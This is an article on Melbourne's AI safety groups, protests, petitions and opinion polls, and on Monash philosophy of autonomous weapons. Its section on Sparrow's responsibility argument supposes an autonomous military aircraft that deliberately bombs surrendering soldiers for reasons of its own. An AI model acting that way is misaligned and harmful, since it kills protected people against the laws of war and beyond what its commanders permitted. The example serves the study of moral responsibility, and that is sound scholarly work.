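# AI safety organising and AI ethics research in Melbourne

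## Melbourne's AI safety groups and university centres

Volunteers and university researchers in Melbourne work on different dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). The volunteers, many of them from the effective altruism movement, fear that AI could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. The researchers mostly study the harm that AI can do to people today, such as unfair decisions about loans or welfare payments.

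The volunteers call their subject AI safety, meaning work to prevent serious accidents, misuse and loss of human control over AI. In principle the term covers everything from a faulty medical device to a runaway superintelligence, but Melbourne's groups mainly use it to refer to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Some members work on alignment, the technical problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Others, in groups such as PauseAI and the Campaign for AI Safety, want a pause in developing the most powerful systems, usually through an international treaty, until developers can show that those systems are safe. AI ethics is the study of how people should build, use and govern AI, with a focus mainly on how it affects people now.

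Most of the ethics research happens at three universities. The Centre for AI and Digital Ethics (CAIDE) at the University of Melbourne works on the ethics and law of AI. Philosophers at Monash University have written on subjects such as autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without a human choosing each one. RMIT University hosts the Australian Research Council Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S), which studies the use of software to make or shape decisions about people. Some mathematicians at the University of Melbourne also work on alignment, so AI safety work in the city is not limited to volunteers.

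### Effective altruism and its conferences

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. AI is only one of its interests. The University of Melbourne Student Union (UMSU) has an EA club, and UMSU's *Effective Altruism* listing names existential risk, global poverty, climate change and animal suffering as popular causes. The club runs courses, career events and socials. Its September 2026 programme included a workshop on writing to members of parliament about animal welfare. At Monash, a first-year science student once asked for help founding a similar club in *Beginning an EA club society at Monash University Australia*, but the outcome is unclear.

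The city-wide chapter, Effective Altruism Melbourne, is older and larger. It hosts informal lunches, talks by visiting effective altruists and group excursions. By March 2026 it had 1,822 members and 228 past events on the events site Meetup. The number of events is the better guide to the group's activity, since joining online takes only a click. Effective Altruism Melbourne (2020) described two socials a month (one at a cheap vegetarian or vegan restaurant), a discussion group on the third Saturday in the suburb of Fitzroy, and a larger event about every second month. The group promised newcomers philosophy, science, economics and rationality, and did not mention AI.

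Melbourne hosted one of the first three meetings of EA Global, the movement's main conference series, in 2015. The others were near San Francisco and in Oxford. The organisers announced the Melbourne dates in *Save the date for EA Global in August* before settling on a venue, and said only that each meeting had a few hundred places. The rest of the record is thin, mostly recorded talks and memories. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2015) gave a talk there, *Repugnant Interventions*, on how to choose between causes, and Peter Singer (2015) gave one, *The most good you should do*, on more effective philanthropy. In a comment on *10 years of EA Global*, one attendee recalled a small, simple weekend with carrot sticks, corn chips and hummus for catering. That person arrived knowing nobody and later worked with many of the people in the conference photograph.

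Community organisers run a regional version called EAGx. The first in Australia was held in Melbourne in 2016, and Singer was again the best-known speaker. Its subjects included Indigenous health, animal rights and foreign aid (Betteridge, 2016, *Effective Altruism Australia conference*). Australia has hosted EAGx every year since, except 2020 and 2021, though not always in Melbourne. A 2023 announcement, *AI Safety Unconference*, referred to EAGx's "return" to the city. Loughhead, Hutton and colleagues organised the 2024 conference in Sydney, which 259 people attended.

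Fodor and Sarre, in *Report and data for EAGxAustralia 2023*, reported that 361 people applied to the 2023 conference, 317 were accepted and 279 attended, including 56 invited speakers. Hutton and Loughhead, in *EAGxAustralasia 2025 Retrospective*, reported that 242 people attended in 2025. The advertisement for that conference, *EAGxAustralasia 2025*, had invited people to join "300+" others. *EAGxAustralasia 2026* gave the same number for the conference in late November 2026, so the figure is best read as a target.

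| Conference in Melbourne | Dates | Venue | Attendance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EA Global 2015 | 14–16 August (as planned) | Not known | Not known | *Save the date for EA Global in August* |
| EAGxAustralia 2016 | Before mid-September | Not known | Not known | Betteridge |
| EAGxAustralia 2023 | 22–24 September | University of Melbourne | 279 | Fodor and Sarre |
| EAGxAustralasia 2025 | 28–30 November | Melbourne Connect | 242 | Hutton and Loughhead |
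| EAGxAustralasia 2026 | 27–29 November (as planned) | Melbourne Connect | 300+ expected | *EAGxAustralasia 2026* |

Attendance fell slightly between 2023 and 2025, while public interest in AI grew greatly. The organising became more professional. It took 23 people about 2,440 hours in 2023 and six people about 1,580 hours in 2025, under the national body Effective Altruism Australia. These headcounts don't measure how many people work on AI. None of the sessions that attendees praised most often in 2025 had AI in its title. They dealt with mental health, aid to the Pacific, mid-career changes, policy advocacy and businesses that give to charity.

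### The AI safety groups

AI Safety Melbourne is the local group devoted entirely to AI. Its listed organiser is Chris Leong, and it held its launch at 139 Swanston Street in the city centre. The listing gives no launch date, but the group existed by September 2023, when its convenors helped plan a larger event. It welcomes people of any experience level, and its activities include social dinners, presentations, discussions, hackathons (short events where teams build something within a time limit) and submissions to government.

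The larger event was an unconference, a meeting at which the participants set the programme. Its organisers timed it for people travelling to EAGx in September 2023 and described it in detail in *What we learned from running an Australian AI Safety Unconference*. They gave the date as Friday 22 October, evidently a mistake for September. They planned the event in six weeks. A donor, Soroush Pour, gave A$2,000, a student group found free rooms at the University of Melbourne, and 41 of about 60 registered people attended. Participants wrote session titles on sticky notes, grouped them on a whiteboard and cast three votes each.

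The votes are a small but direct record of what this community cared about. A debate for and against a moratorium on AI development got the most votes, with nine, followed by a session on the human-like features of language models, with seven. Two sessions got six votes each, one on whether Australia and New Zealand matter for AI safety and one on developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms inside a neural network as it trains. "Talking about risk (without sounding crazy)" got five. Sessions on present harms got fewer votes, with three for one on building coalitions by linking policies on existential risk to the risks of current AI, and one for a session on near-term misinformation. Not everybody voted, and the 41 people there had chosen to spend a Friday on AI safety, so they don't represent a wider population. Still, the organisers thought the coalition question deserved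 its own event, and named "coalition building between AI safety and AI ethics" as a topic to develop. They also noticed that men outnumbered women by about eight to one.

The 2023 event was free and open to anyone who registered, but the organisers planned *AI Safety Unconference, Melbourne 2025* as a "highly selective" day for about 50 people, who had to apply and then buy a ticket. They wanted participants who already knew the fundamentals and were working in AI safety or moving into it. The event was scheduled for 28 November 2025 at Melbourne Connect, hours before EAGx began in the same building, and was to open with short talks on technical progress and policy. Good Ancestors Policy, an Australian advocacy organisation, was the fiscal sponsor.

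University of Melbourne students can also join the Responsible AI Development club (RAID). It appears in the Effective Altruism Forum's directory of groups, with events going back to 2023, but its aims don't fit neatly into either AI safety or AI ethics. In UMSU's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Development* listing, the club offers to teach students to build AI tools for medicine, law and commerce, to enter them in competitions, and to bring together people who understand the technology and people who understand the ethics. In March 2026 it held a careers and research event with the regional network AI Safety Australia and New Zealand, where PauseAI argued for a pause. RAID is therefore one of the few places where AI enthusiasts who want to build the technology, students of its ethics and campaigners for a pause have met.

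Alignment reading groups, in which students work through research papers together, are less well documented. No syllabus or attendance list from one at a Melbourne university seems to be public, so any estimate of their size or influence is a guess.

In 2023 the federal government held a consultation on "Safe and Responsible AI". Alexander Saeri, who managed that year's unconference, counted more than 70 community submissions calling for stronger institutions to govern AI risk. He described their reception as cool. The industry minister, Ed Husic, had dismissed catastrophic risk in a newspaper article that June, and at a public meeting in August a senior adviser compared regulating advanced AI to the Wright brothers planning the rules for a colony on Mars. A few months later Australia signed an international declaration recognising such risks as serious. Saeri wrote that he would "like to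 think" the community's work had contributed. The evidence supports little more than that hope, because the signature also followed a great deal of diplomacy by other governments.

### What the organisers have counted

Most of the figures these groups publish about their own effect count connections, meaning new and useful acquaintances. Yanni Kyriacos, an organiser of AI Safety Australia and New Zealand, analysed eight months of its meetups in Sydney, Melbourne, Brisbane, Wellington and Canberra. Each drew about ten people, roughly half of them new, mostly through LinkedIn and email. Kyriacos estimated that each new connection cost around $6. Fodor and Sarre put the comparable figure for EAGx in 2023 at US$63, with 7.31 connections per attendee, against an average of US$152 for EAGx conferences in 2022.

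Those figures help an organiser choose between a dinner and a conference, but they reveal very little about AI safety. Ten people at a table form 45 possible pairs, so a count of connections rises quickly with attendance, whatever the guests talk about. Hutton and Loughhead explain that EAGx organisers count each connection twice, once for each person. The meetups also depend on unpaid coordinators. The cost per connection does not show whether anyone changed career, produced research or was still in touch a year later.

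Fodor and Tidmarsh, who sat on the 2023 EAGx committee, ran a more demanding evaluation. They surveyed people who were about to attend the conference and a comparison group of non-attendees from EA mailing lists and Facebook groups, then asked both groups the same questions six months later. The questions covered topics such as EA events attended, friends in the movement, donations, volunteering, job applications, and how much priority each cause deserved, including AI risk. To estimate the conference's effect, they subtracted the change among non-attendees from the change among attendees.

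Attendees and non-attendees changed by similar amounts on almost every measure, and of the 20 numerical measures only donations differed significantly. Attendees gave A$43 more than before and non-attendees A$1,263 less, a gap of A$1,306. Fodor and Tidmarsh did not believe this gap reflected a real effect of attending. The survey asked about the past six months, and many Australians give once a year, just before the tax year ends in June. Someone who did this would report a large gift in September and nothing in March. When they excluded the donors they suspected of following this pattern, the gap shrank to A$341 and was no longer significant. The priority people gave to AI risk did not change measurably either.

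*Case control survey of EAGx attendees* compared 38 attendees with 40 non-attendees, and several readers objected that this was too few. One commenter calculated that a study of this size would detect a modest effect (0.2 of a point on the survey's scales) only about 23% of the time, and that a reliable test needed around 200 people in each group. A member of the events team at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports EAGx conferences, argued that most of the value probably comes from a handful of people who find a new job or collaborator, and that an average over everyone would miss them. One commenter gave the example of a first EAGx that had led to a career in community building. Fodor and Tidmarsh had raised both problems themselves. Their result is evidence against the idea that a weekend conference substantially changes the typical attendee, but it cannot rule out a few large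 changes, which might be what matters for a field as small as AI safety in Melbourne. To look for such changes, one of the study's authors suggested interviewing people who already hold high-impact jobs, and their friends, and judging whether the jobholders would have ended up somewhere equally useful without the conferences. The same author conceded that these judgements would rest on huge assumptions.

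### Australian policy in December 2026

The federal government, which these groups lobby, has moved much further towards their position on creating institutions than on binding rules. In September 2024 its industry department proposed mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. That November one of the department's deputy secretaries opened the first Australian AI Safety Forum in Sydney, as Gradient Institute (2024) reported. In late 2025 the government released a National AI Plan and announced an AI Safety Institute, which the Australian Government's *AI Safety Forum 2026* notice described as still being set up. In December 2025, according to PauseAI, the industry minister responded to a petition with 168 signatures by declining to commit to mandatory independent safety evaluations and pointing to voluntary measures instead. The minister also declined to advocate an international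 treaty to pause AI development. The institute had been one of PauseAI's three main policy goals, and its volunteers listed the other two, the treaty and AI guardrails, as not yet achieved.

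## Protests, petitions and opinion polls

### The Campaign for AI Safety

Lobbying in Australia for an AI pause dates back to at least mid-2023, when Nik Samoylov was coordinating the Campaign for AI Safety, which Samoylov had founded, with a few volunteers. It is unclear when the campaign started, but it was responding to government inquiries by early June. It was an Australian association with no clear base in Melbourne, and its firmest link to the city was advertising PauseAI's protests there.

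The Campaign for AI Safety had very little money. In one newsletter it reported a balance of $2,073.24 and said it spent more than that each week. By the end of the financial year on 30 June, it had A$37.33 in the bank (Campaign for AI Safety, 2023).

Samoylov put much of the campaign's effort into testing messages, and hoped to write a handbook on how to explain existential risk and argue for a moratorium. Anyone could contribute a short narrative, which the campaign would test in a survey to see whether it persuaded people. It tested billboards the same way. It also ran a trial radio advertisement on two stations in Cairns, in northern Queensland. The trial led Samoylov to conclude that an advertisement has to mention AI several times, because some listeners tune in halfway through. This is sensible advice for radio, but it doesn't show whether the advertisement changed anyone's mind.

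The surveys were more informative. People, especially older people, had reacted badly to the phrase "God-like AI", so Samoylov tested alternatives. Such tests can identify wording that puts people off, but they can't show that a billboard leads to a change in the law. The campaign's next billboards went up only in San Francisco, away from Australian voters.

The campaign also ran a competition for students to draft a treaty for a moratorium on large-scale research into AI capabilities. It recruited well beyond Australia, with publicity in a Harvard newsletter and on Instagram (Samoylov, 2023). A team of three won. *Update from Campaign for AI Safety* (Samoylov, 2023) listed three inquiries that the campaign meant to answer within about two months, one each in the United States, Britain and Australia. The volunteers sent the British response on 20 June and later began work on a submission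 to an inquiry in New South Wales. Samoylov and a few helpers also wrote a list of demands for Australian and American policymakers, "Strong and appropriate regulation of advanced AI to protect humanity".

The campaign published an opinion poll at the end of August 2023 and was still preparing submissions after that. It is unclear when or why its public activity stopped.

Some effective altruists doubted that anyone should take this message to the general public. A supporter who reposted one of the Campaign for AI Safety's newsletters on the Effective Altruism Forum declared that the debate over whether to do mass outreach was over, because it was already happening. Another reader, who admired Samoylov's narrative testing, called this hostile and argued that policy and advocacy are complicated, with a decent chance that people could accidentally do significant harm to later efforts. The supporter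 replied that "analysis paralysis" could be lethal, and that only a few months were left to get a pause in place if people wanted a 90% chance of survival.

More than three years have passed without a pause. This doesn't refute the supporter, whose claim was about the odds of eventual survival, but campaigners had more time to test their messages than the supporter feared. The objection is also hard to check. Confirming it would take evidence that clumsy campaigning had made politicians or voters less willing to listen, and a campaign with A$37.33 in the bank was probably too small to have had much effect either way.

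### Protests in Melbourne

On Friday 16 June 2023 PauseAI protested outside the Melbourne Convention and Exhibition Centre, where Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was speaking. PauseAI (2023) asked supporters to come from 1.30 pm, when the audience arrived, and again from 4.30 pm, when it left. The protesters wanted the Australian government to take the lead in pausing the development of more powerful AI, and to press for a pause at the safety summit Britain was to host later that year. Michael Huang organised the protest, and Samoylov wrote that "several activists" took part. PauseAI's Australian progress page dates the event to February 2023, evidently by mistake.

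In its press release for the protest, PauseAI cited a survey in which estimates of the risk of extinction from AI ranged from 2% to 98%, with an average of 30%. When estimates differ that much, the average is a poor guide to the risk. The better argument for PauseAI's position is that even people near the bottom of the range saw a danger that most industries would never be allowed to impose on the public.

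Melbourne was one of seven places, in six countries, where PauseAI and its allies called protests for 21 October 2023, shortly before the British summit. The organisers wanted governments to ban companies from building a superintelligence, and to apply regulations and hardware restrictions before training begins, because a new capability is very hard to contain once it exists. The turnout in Melbourne is not known.

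The next documented protest was on Saturday 8 February 2025, on the lawn outside the State Library, two days before an international AI summit opened in Paris. The day before the protest, Swan (2025) reported in *'Most Dangerous Technology Ever'* that a dozen people had registered and that the organisers hoped for more. PauseAI Australia's event page, *AI Safety Protest, Melbourne, Australia*, lists 13 people as having gone. Event sites often count registrations, so actual attendance could have been a little higher or lower.

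PauseAI complained that the summit's organisers had pushed safety down the agenda, and called on the Australian government to argue for safety in Paris. The industry minister, Ed Husic, did not go, though senior officials did. PauseAI's larger demand was a treaty to halt the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, until developers could build such systems safely and democratically. Huang told Swan that the world needed research into whether safe AI was possible, and a global moratorium if it wasn't. The protest got a dozen people's views into a major newspaper, probably the most a gathering of that size could achieve.

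PauseAI Australia has since described its aim as a pause on "smarter-than-human general AI" until there is a credible plan to make it safe. This is a looser demand than the old GPT-4 threshold, which developers had already passed by the time of the State Library protest and which would have stopped work at once. Developers could now continue until AI became smarter than humans, a point that nobody has agreed how to measure.

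PauseAI cites two cases of international restraint to show that a country of Australia's size can matter: the 1982 ban on whaling, which Australia supported although it had once hunted whales, and the 1987 agreement to protect the ozone layer. In both cases there was already physical evidence of damage, whereas PauseAI is asking governments to give up a valuable technology mainly because of a forecast.

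The State Library protest helped create a national organisation. According to PauseAI Australia, Huang started the effort with the protest, which also inspired a volunteer named Peter to found a Canberra chapter. The two became co-directors. Much of the activity then moved to Canberra, where volunteers put up posters, met local politicians and questioned federal ones at public events. PauseAI's entries for January to April 2026 include no street protest in Melbourne.

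The movement was still small. At a festival stall in November 2025, 34 people stopped to talk for more than a minute, and two of them posed for its photo petition. In January 2026 its newsletter had 70 subscribers. The next month it joined groups in 14 other countries to lobby delegates to an AI summit in India. The joint petition gathered 2,000 signatures, about 70 of them from the Australian campaign.

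### Two petitions and an institute

Samoylov's petition EN5163 to the House of Representatives was open until 12 July 2023, and the Campaign for AI Safety urged its readers to sign quickly. It had 53 signatures in late June. The petition reached the House on 31 July and went to Husic, who had 90 days to respond. The Campaign for AI Safety did not give a final count when it announced this, and Husic's answer is not known. A similar British petition for a global moratorium had 38 signatures at that point.

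PauseAI's petition, EN7777, was open for 30 days in September 2025 and collected 168 signatures. It asked the House to pass a law requiring every future frontier AI system to undergo rigorous independent safety evaluations, and to push for a treaty pausing frontier development until global safety mechanisms were in place. The minister replied but committed to neither. Ministers are expected to answer petitions that meet the House's requirements, so the reply is not a sign that the petitioners had influence.

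The AI Safety Institute looks more like a success. PauseAI lists it as a goal met but doesn't explicitly claim to have caused it. PauseAI probably doesn't deserve much credit, because EN7777 asked for compulsory evaluations and a treaty, and most of the politicians the group's volunteers recorded meeting in 2025 belonged to the Australian Capital Territory's assembly, which doesn't control federal agencies.

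People with better access to government also asked for an institute. Greg Sadler, the head of Good Ancestors, coordinated Australians for AI Safety, which campaigned for one before the 2025 federal election. In *Australians for AI Safety launches new election campaign*, Sadler criticised Australia for being the only signatory that had yet to meet a formal commitment. The philosopher Toby Ord added that an institute would give Australia a part in guiding the technology internationally. Kate Chaney, a member of the federal parliament who could lobby ministers directly, offered a discussion paper on the case for an institute in *Making Technology Safe*. *As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer*, published in The Strategist, made the case on national security grounds. It argued that Australia needed its own capacity because the United States was deregulating its technology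 sector, which made American laboratories less likely to deal with dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control themselves.

PauseAI may have added slightly to this pressure. Crediting it with more would require evidence such as a minister or official saying that its volunteers had changed a decision.

Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, has since said in a speech that the institute is operating and testing the most powerful models. That is valuable, but it falls well short of the law requested in EN7777, which would stop a system from going ahead unless it passed testing.

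### The Docklands forum

Other groups in Melbourne besides PauseAI want the public to have more say over AI. Two Deakin University laboratories, with the Information Rights Project and Common Edge, presented *Rage Against the Machines*, a day of public discussion scheduled for 23 November 2026 at the Library at the Dock in Docklands. Early tickets cost $70. A free, invitation-only workshop was to follow the next day for people who wanted to plan and act on the answers from the discussion.

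The programme had a keynote and four conversations, which covered data centres and energy; power and surveillance; attention and dissent; and what "AI on our terms" would require. The organisers' main question was who decides how Australia builds and uses AI, and who answers for the results. Their announcement did not call for a pause or mention extinction.

The two groups still share a complaint. Huang told Swan that the protesters wanted public discussion "instead of companies just determining the future", which would have fitted easily into the Docklands programme. They differ on the remedy, because PauseAI has a specific demand that only governments acting together could meet, while the forum began with questions, most of which a state government, a university or a workplace could act on alone. There is some common ground, as PauseAI's volunteers also asked Canberra politicians and conservationists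 about their data centre policies in early 2026.

### The Roy Morgan polls

To find out what the wider public thought, not only the committed few who protest or sign petitions, the Campaign for AI Safety commissioned a poll from the research company Roy Morgan, which surveyed Australians by text message. Roy Morgan published the results in *Majority of Australians believe artificial intelligence creates more problems than it solves* (2023) and repeated the main questions two years later for *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025).

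| | August 2023 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 1,481, aged 16 and over | 3,543, aged 18 and over |
| AI creates more problems than it solves | 57% | 65% |
| AI presents a risk of human extinction in the next two decades | 20% | 25% |
| Sampling error on the extinction figure | ±2.0 points | ±1.4 points |

The errors in the last row come from the standard formula for a simple random sample, with 95% confidence. To judge whether the rise from 20% to 25% could be chance, the two errors have to be combined. For proportions p₁ and p₂ from samples of n₁ and n₂ people, the standard error of the difference is

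√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂] = √[(0.20 × 0.80)/1,481 + (0.25 × 0.75)/3,543] ≈ 0.0127

or about 1.3 percentage points. The rise of five points is nearly four times that, and the 95% range for the true rise runs from about 2.5 to 7.5 points. Chance alone would very rarely produce such a gap.

The real uncertainty is somewhat larger, because Roy Morgan weighted the answers to match the population. In 2023, 903 of the 1,481 respondents (61%) said that AI creates more problems than it solves, and weighting lowered that to 57%. But the rise in the extinction figure would still be statistically significant unless weighting made the variance about four times as large. The change in minimum age matters even less, because people aged 16 and 17 are only about 3% of Australians over 15, and leaving them out could not have moved the result by more than about a point. The rise was probably real, although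 two polls can't show whether it was steady or what caused it.

The figures for smaller areas are much less reliable. The share of Tasmanians who saw a risk of extinction fell from 37% in 2023, the highest of any state, to 15% in 2025, the lowest. Tasmania has about 2% of Australia's population, so a proportional sample would have included only about 30 Tasmanians in 2023, and a few different answers would have changed the result greatly. Melbourne's figure in 2023 was 24%, against 20% nationally. The city had perhaps 290 respondents, which would give a margin of error of about five points, so the poll doesn't show that Melburnians were unusually afraid of AI. In 2025 the figure for the whole of Victoria was 22%, slightly below the national average.

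### How wording changes the answer

For its general question about AI, Roy Morgan gave half the sample the statement that AI "creates more problems than it solves" and the other half the reverse, because people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them. The extinction question lacked this safeguard. Roy Morgan asked everyone whether AI posed "a risk of human extinction in the next two decades" and reported only yes and no answers.

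The word "risk" is the main difficulty. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could reasonably answer yes, because 1% is a terrible risk, or no, because it almost certainly won't happen. The poll therefore can't separate people who think catastrophe is likely from people who won't rule it out. Samoylov's comment on the 2023 result, that one in five Australians "anticipates the risk of human extinction", could easily be heard as meaning that one in five expect it, which the poll does not show.

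In 2025, 65% of respondents to a Roy Morgan poll said AI creates more problems than it solves. The share fell to 61% when the question added "for you personally", and in Victoria it fell from 64% to 56%. Many people evidently think AI is worse for the country than for themselves.

Concern about catastrophe can look much more common when polls ask about priorities. Australians for AI Safety's *AI Leaders Call for Safety Commitments Ahead of the Federal Election* cited a survey in which Australians supported a new government body to regulate AI and made preventing "dangerous and catastrophic" outcomes the top priority. This is compatible with Roy Morgan's finding that 75% said AI presents no risk of extinction within 20 years, because a catastrophe can fall far short of extinction and people can want a government to guard against something they don't expect to happen.

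The reasons people gave in their own words are a better guide to what worries them. In 2023, those who thought AI creates more problems than it solves most often mentioned job losses, followed by the need for regulation and potential misuse. In 2025, the five leading reasons were the loss of critical thinking and creativity (20%), inaccurate answers (19%), environmental damage (18%), misinformation and deepfakes (17%) and job losses (14%). Extinction was not among the five, but respondents were explaining their general view of AI rather than ranking its dangers, so some may have feared extinction without mentioning it. In 2023, those who thought AI creates more problems than it solves were also more likely to see a risk of extinction (28%, compared with 10% of everyone else).

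This is awkward for campaigners whose main message is extinction. In October 2025, a quarter of adults said that AI poses such a risk, weeks after the petition EN7777 had collected 168 signatures. Lack of publicity partly explains the gap, since most of those adults had probably never heard of the petition, but answering yes to a text message also takes far less conviction than joining a campaign. Campaigners would probably reach more people by talking about jobs, false information or data centres, as the Docklands organisers did with energy and surveillance. But PauseAI could win those people over and still end up with laws on deepfakes and water use that would do nothing to stop a superintelligence.

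## Philosophical and legal argument at Monash and the University of Melbourne

### Who answers for a robot's war crime?

Philosophers at Monash were writing about dangerous machines years before Melbourne's volunteers began to organise. Robert Sparrow, in *Killer Robots* (2007), argued that armies should not use autonomous weapon systems, because nobody could fairly take the blame for what they did. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

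1. In a just war, someone must be morally and legally responsible for each killing.
2. When a truly autonomous weapon kills, neither its programmers, nor the commander who sent it, nor the machine itself can fairly bear that responsibility.
3. It is therefore wrong to use such a weapon.

Sparrow bases the first premise on respect. He argues that an army that kills people without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin, and that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. Responsibility also matters in practice, because courts can't prosecute war crimes for which nobody is responsible. Sparrow accepts that accidents in war will cause some deaths that are nobody's fault, but he objects to a weapon that makes this the usual outcome.

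To test the second premise, Sparrow imagines an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The bombing does not result from a targeting error or a confused order. The AI has reasons for it, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or that the attack would frighten other troops. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge.

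The programmers are to blame if they were negligent, but they may have warned the army that the system sometimes attacks the wrong people, in which case the army took on the risk. A system that learns from experience can also make choices that its programmers did not intend and could not have predicted. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for such choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

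The case for blaming the commander seems stronger, but Sparrow argues that punishing the officer becomes less fair the more a weapon makes its own choices. Armies prefer to treat autonomous weapons like artillery, where the officer who orders a barrage is responsible even for shells that land off target. Unlike a stray shell, however, the aircraft chose to bomb the column.

The only remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Holding it responsible would mean being able to punish it, and on Sparrow's account punishment has to make the offender suffer. Dismantling the aircraft would mean little to the soldiers' families unless the aircraft could suffer in a way that people took seriously. If it could, it would be a moral person, and sending it to war would no longer spare soldiers' lives, since the machine would itself be a soldier.

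Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully but too immature to be fully responsible for what they do. An army could still choose to punish the commander every time. Sparrow allows for this by concluding, more cautiously than his three steps imply, that using such weapons is unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

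Sparrow expected that requiring a human to approve every attack would work for a while and then fail, because combat is getting too fast for human decisions, enemies can jam the radio link, and a country that kept humans in control would be at a disadvantage against one that didn't. Approval may also mean little if the person giving it relies on a computer to identify the targets.

### Replies to the responsibility argument

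Critics have mostly attacked the second premise. Marcus Schulzke's *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* argued that the military chain of command already provides a way to assign responsibility. Armies are used to dividing it among many people, none of whom has full control. In the case of the surrendering soldiers, investigators could ask who approved the aircraft for use near troops likely to surrender, who tested it and who ignored earlier warnings.

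Holding the chain of command responsible works well when somebody was careless, but Sparrow designed his example so that everyone in the chain could have acted reasonably and the soldiers would still be dead. Defenders of the chain of command would have to say either that sending out an unpredictable weapon is always careless, which comes close to Sparrow's own conclusion, or that nobody is at fault for some deliberate killings of prisoners.

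Another reply is that a senior officer could agree in advance, as a condition of high rank, to answer for whatever the machine does. This deals with the unfairness to the officer, who could have refused the post, but it is less clear that it satisfies the families. The officer could then be tried, but would be punished for a killing they neither chose nor could have prevented.

A third group of critics doubts that responsibility is the main issue. Engineers build aircraft and bridges to an accepted level of risk, and people use them knowing that a few will fail without anyone being at fault. These critics would judge a weapon by whether it keeps the risk low and shares it fairly. Suppose human troops would kill surrendering soldiers one time in 50, and the machine one time in 1,000. A soldier about to surrender would have good reason to prefer facing the machine, even though there might be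 nobody to put on trial if it killed them. This is the most persuasive of the replies, but nobody has the figures needed to make the comparison.

Michael Robillard's *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that a machine that makes real decisions is responsible for them, and that otherwise the responsibility lies with the people and institutions behind it. Sparrow's best answer is the comparison with child soldiers, because children make real decisions for which adults don't hold them fully responsible, though this doesn't show that any machine resembles a child in this way. In *Robots and respect* (2016), Sparrow acknowledged that the responsibility argument had been controversial and probably relied on a more demanding idea of autonomy than some planned weapons would meet.

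### From responsibility to respect

*Robots and respect* therefore uses a looser definition, which doesn't require a weapon to have desires or a mind. A weapon counts as autonomous if it can identify and choose targets without human oversight, and is complex enough that some uncertainty remains about what it will attack even when it works perfectly.

Sparrow begins by conceding much to his opponents. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin had argued that robots could behave better in war than people because they don't feel fear or anger and can take greater risks to confirm a target. Sparrow replies that telling a rifle from a folded umbrella is hard for a machine, and that recognising a legitimate target is harder still. In some countries men carry guns as a matter of honour, and a badly wounded soldier, whom the law protects, can look just like one lying in ambush. Computer vision has improved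 greatly since 2016, so the umbrella example is weaker now, but the wounded soldier remains a difficult case because recognising him depends on understanding the situation.

These problems are smaller where there are few civilians. Submarines, tanks and military aircraft are fairly easy to identify, and an army could restrict the weapon to a defined area. Sparrow accepts that autonomous weapons might be more reliable than humans in such places, and rejects the claim that they are indiscriminate by nature. Recognising surrender would still be a problem. Sparrow mentions a "surrender beacon" that troops could switch on, but it wouldn't help someone unconscious.

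Sparrow also denies that it is enough for a machine to do better than human soldiers. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants can't excuse this by saying that other soldiers kill three. People are entitled to expect soldiers to comply fully with the rules, even if soldiers often fall short. Sending a machine that will predictably break the rules is defensible only if the number of deaths is all that matters. Arkin's supporters could reply that commanders also send human troops knowing that some of them will break the rules.

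Sparrow then argues that a machine would be objectionable even if it hit only legitimate targets. He draws on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who argued that people must treat their enemies as persons even in war. In Sparrow's view, a soldier who decides to shoot an enemy has at least recognised that a person is there and judged that the rules allow the killing. If a machine decides, nobody has recognised the person who dies or made that judgement.

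Sparrow sees a serious difficulty with this. If the robot is just a tool, the relationship that matters is between the enemy and the officer who launched it. That officer doesn't know who will die, but neither does someone who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates or lays a mine. Few people think every missile launch violates the respect owed to an enemy.

The remaining argument concerns what using the weapon expresses. Armies may kill their enemies in horrible ways, but mutilating a corpse is a war crime, even though the dead can't suffer. Mutilation is wrong because it shows contempt, and what counts as contempt depends partly on convention. Sparrow cites a survey that found strong public hostility to robots that kill people, and interprets this hostility as a widely shared belief that such killing is degrading. Sparrow therefore supports a treaty that would ban the weapons as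 evil in themselves, while admitting that the case is "(much) weaker" than their opponents might like.

Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves argued in *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* (2016) that there is no real moral difference between autonomous weapons and weapons that armies already accept. They also argued that if a robot would kill fewer civilians than human soldiers on the same mission, sending the robot is compatible with respect. This second point is hard to dismiss because civilians are also owed respect, and most would probably think it more disrespectful to let extra civilians die so that enemy soldiers are killed by humans rather than robots.

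The appeal to convention is also weak because conventions change. If people got used to killer robots, as they have to long-range missiles, using them would no longer express contempt and Sparrow's objection would fade. That gives campaigners a reason to seek a ban soon, but it also suggests that the ban would protect a current feeling as much as a permanent moral truth. Sparrow answers that people once accepted chemical weapons too, and that a successful ban would later be seen as recognising something that had always been true. Sparrow's later *Robots and Respect Revisited* moves from individual weapons to whole military operations.

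### The Martens clause and the United Nations talks

Public revulsion may also matter in law, through the Martens clause. Under the clause, established custom, the principles of humanity and "the dictates of public conscience" still protect civilians and combatants where no treaty covers a case. It first appeared in the Hague Convention of 1899, and versions of it are in the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their 1977 protocols. Sparrow discussed it in a 2017 essay on ethics as a source of law for the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so moral objections like Sparrow's can enter legal argument through the clause.

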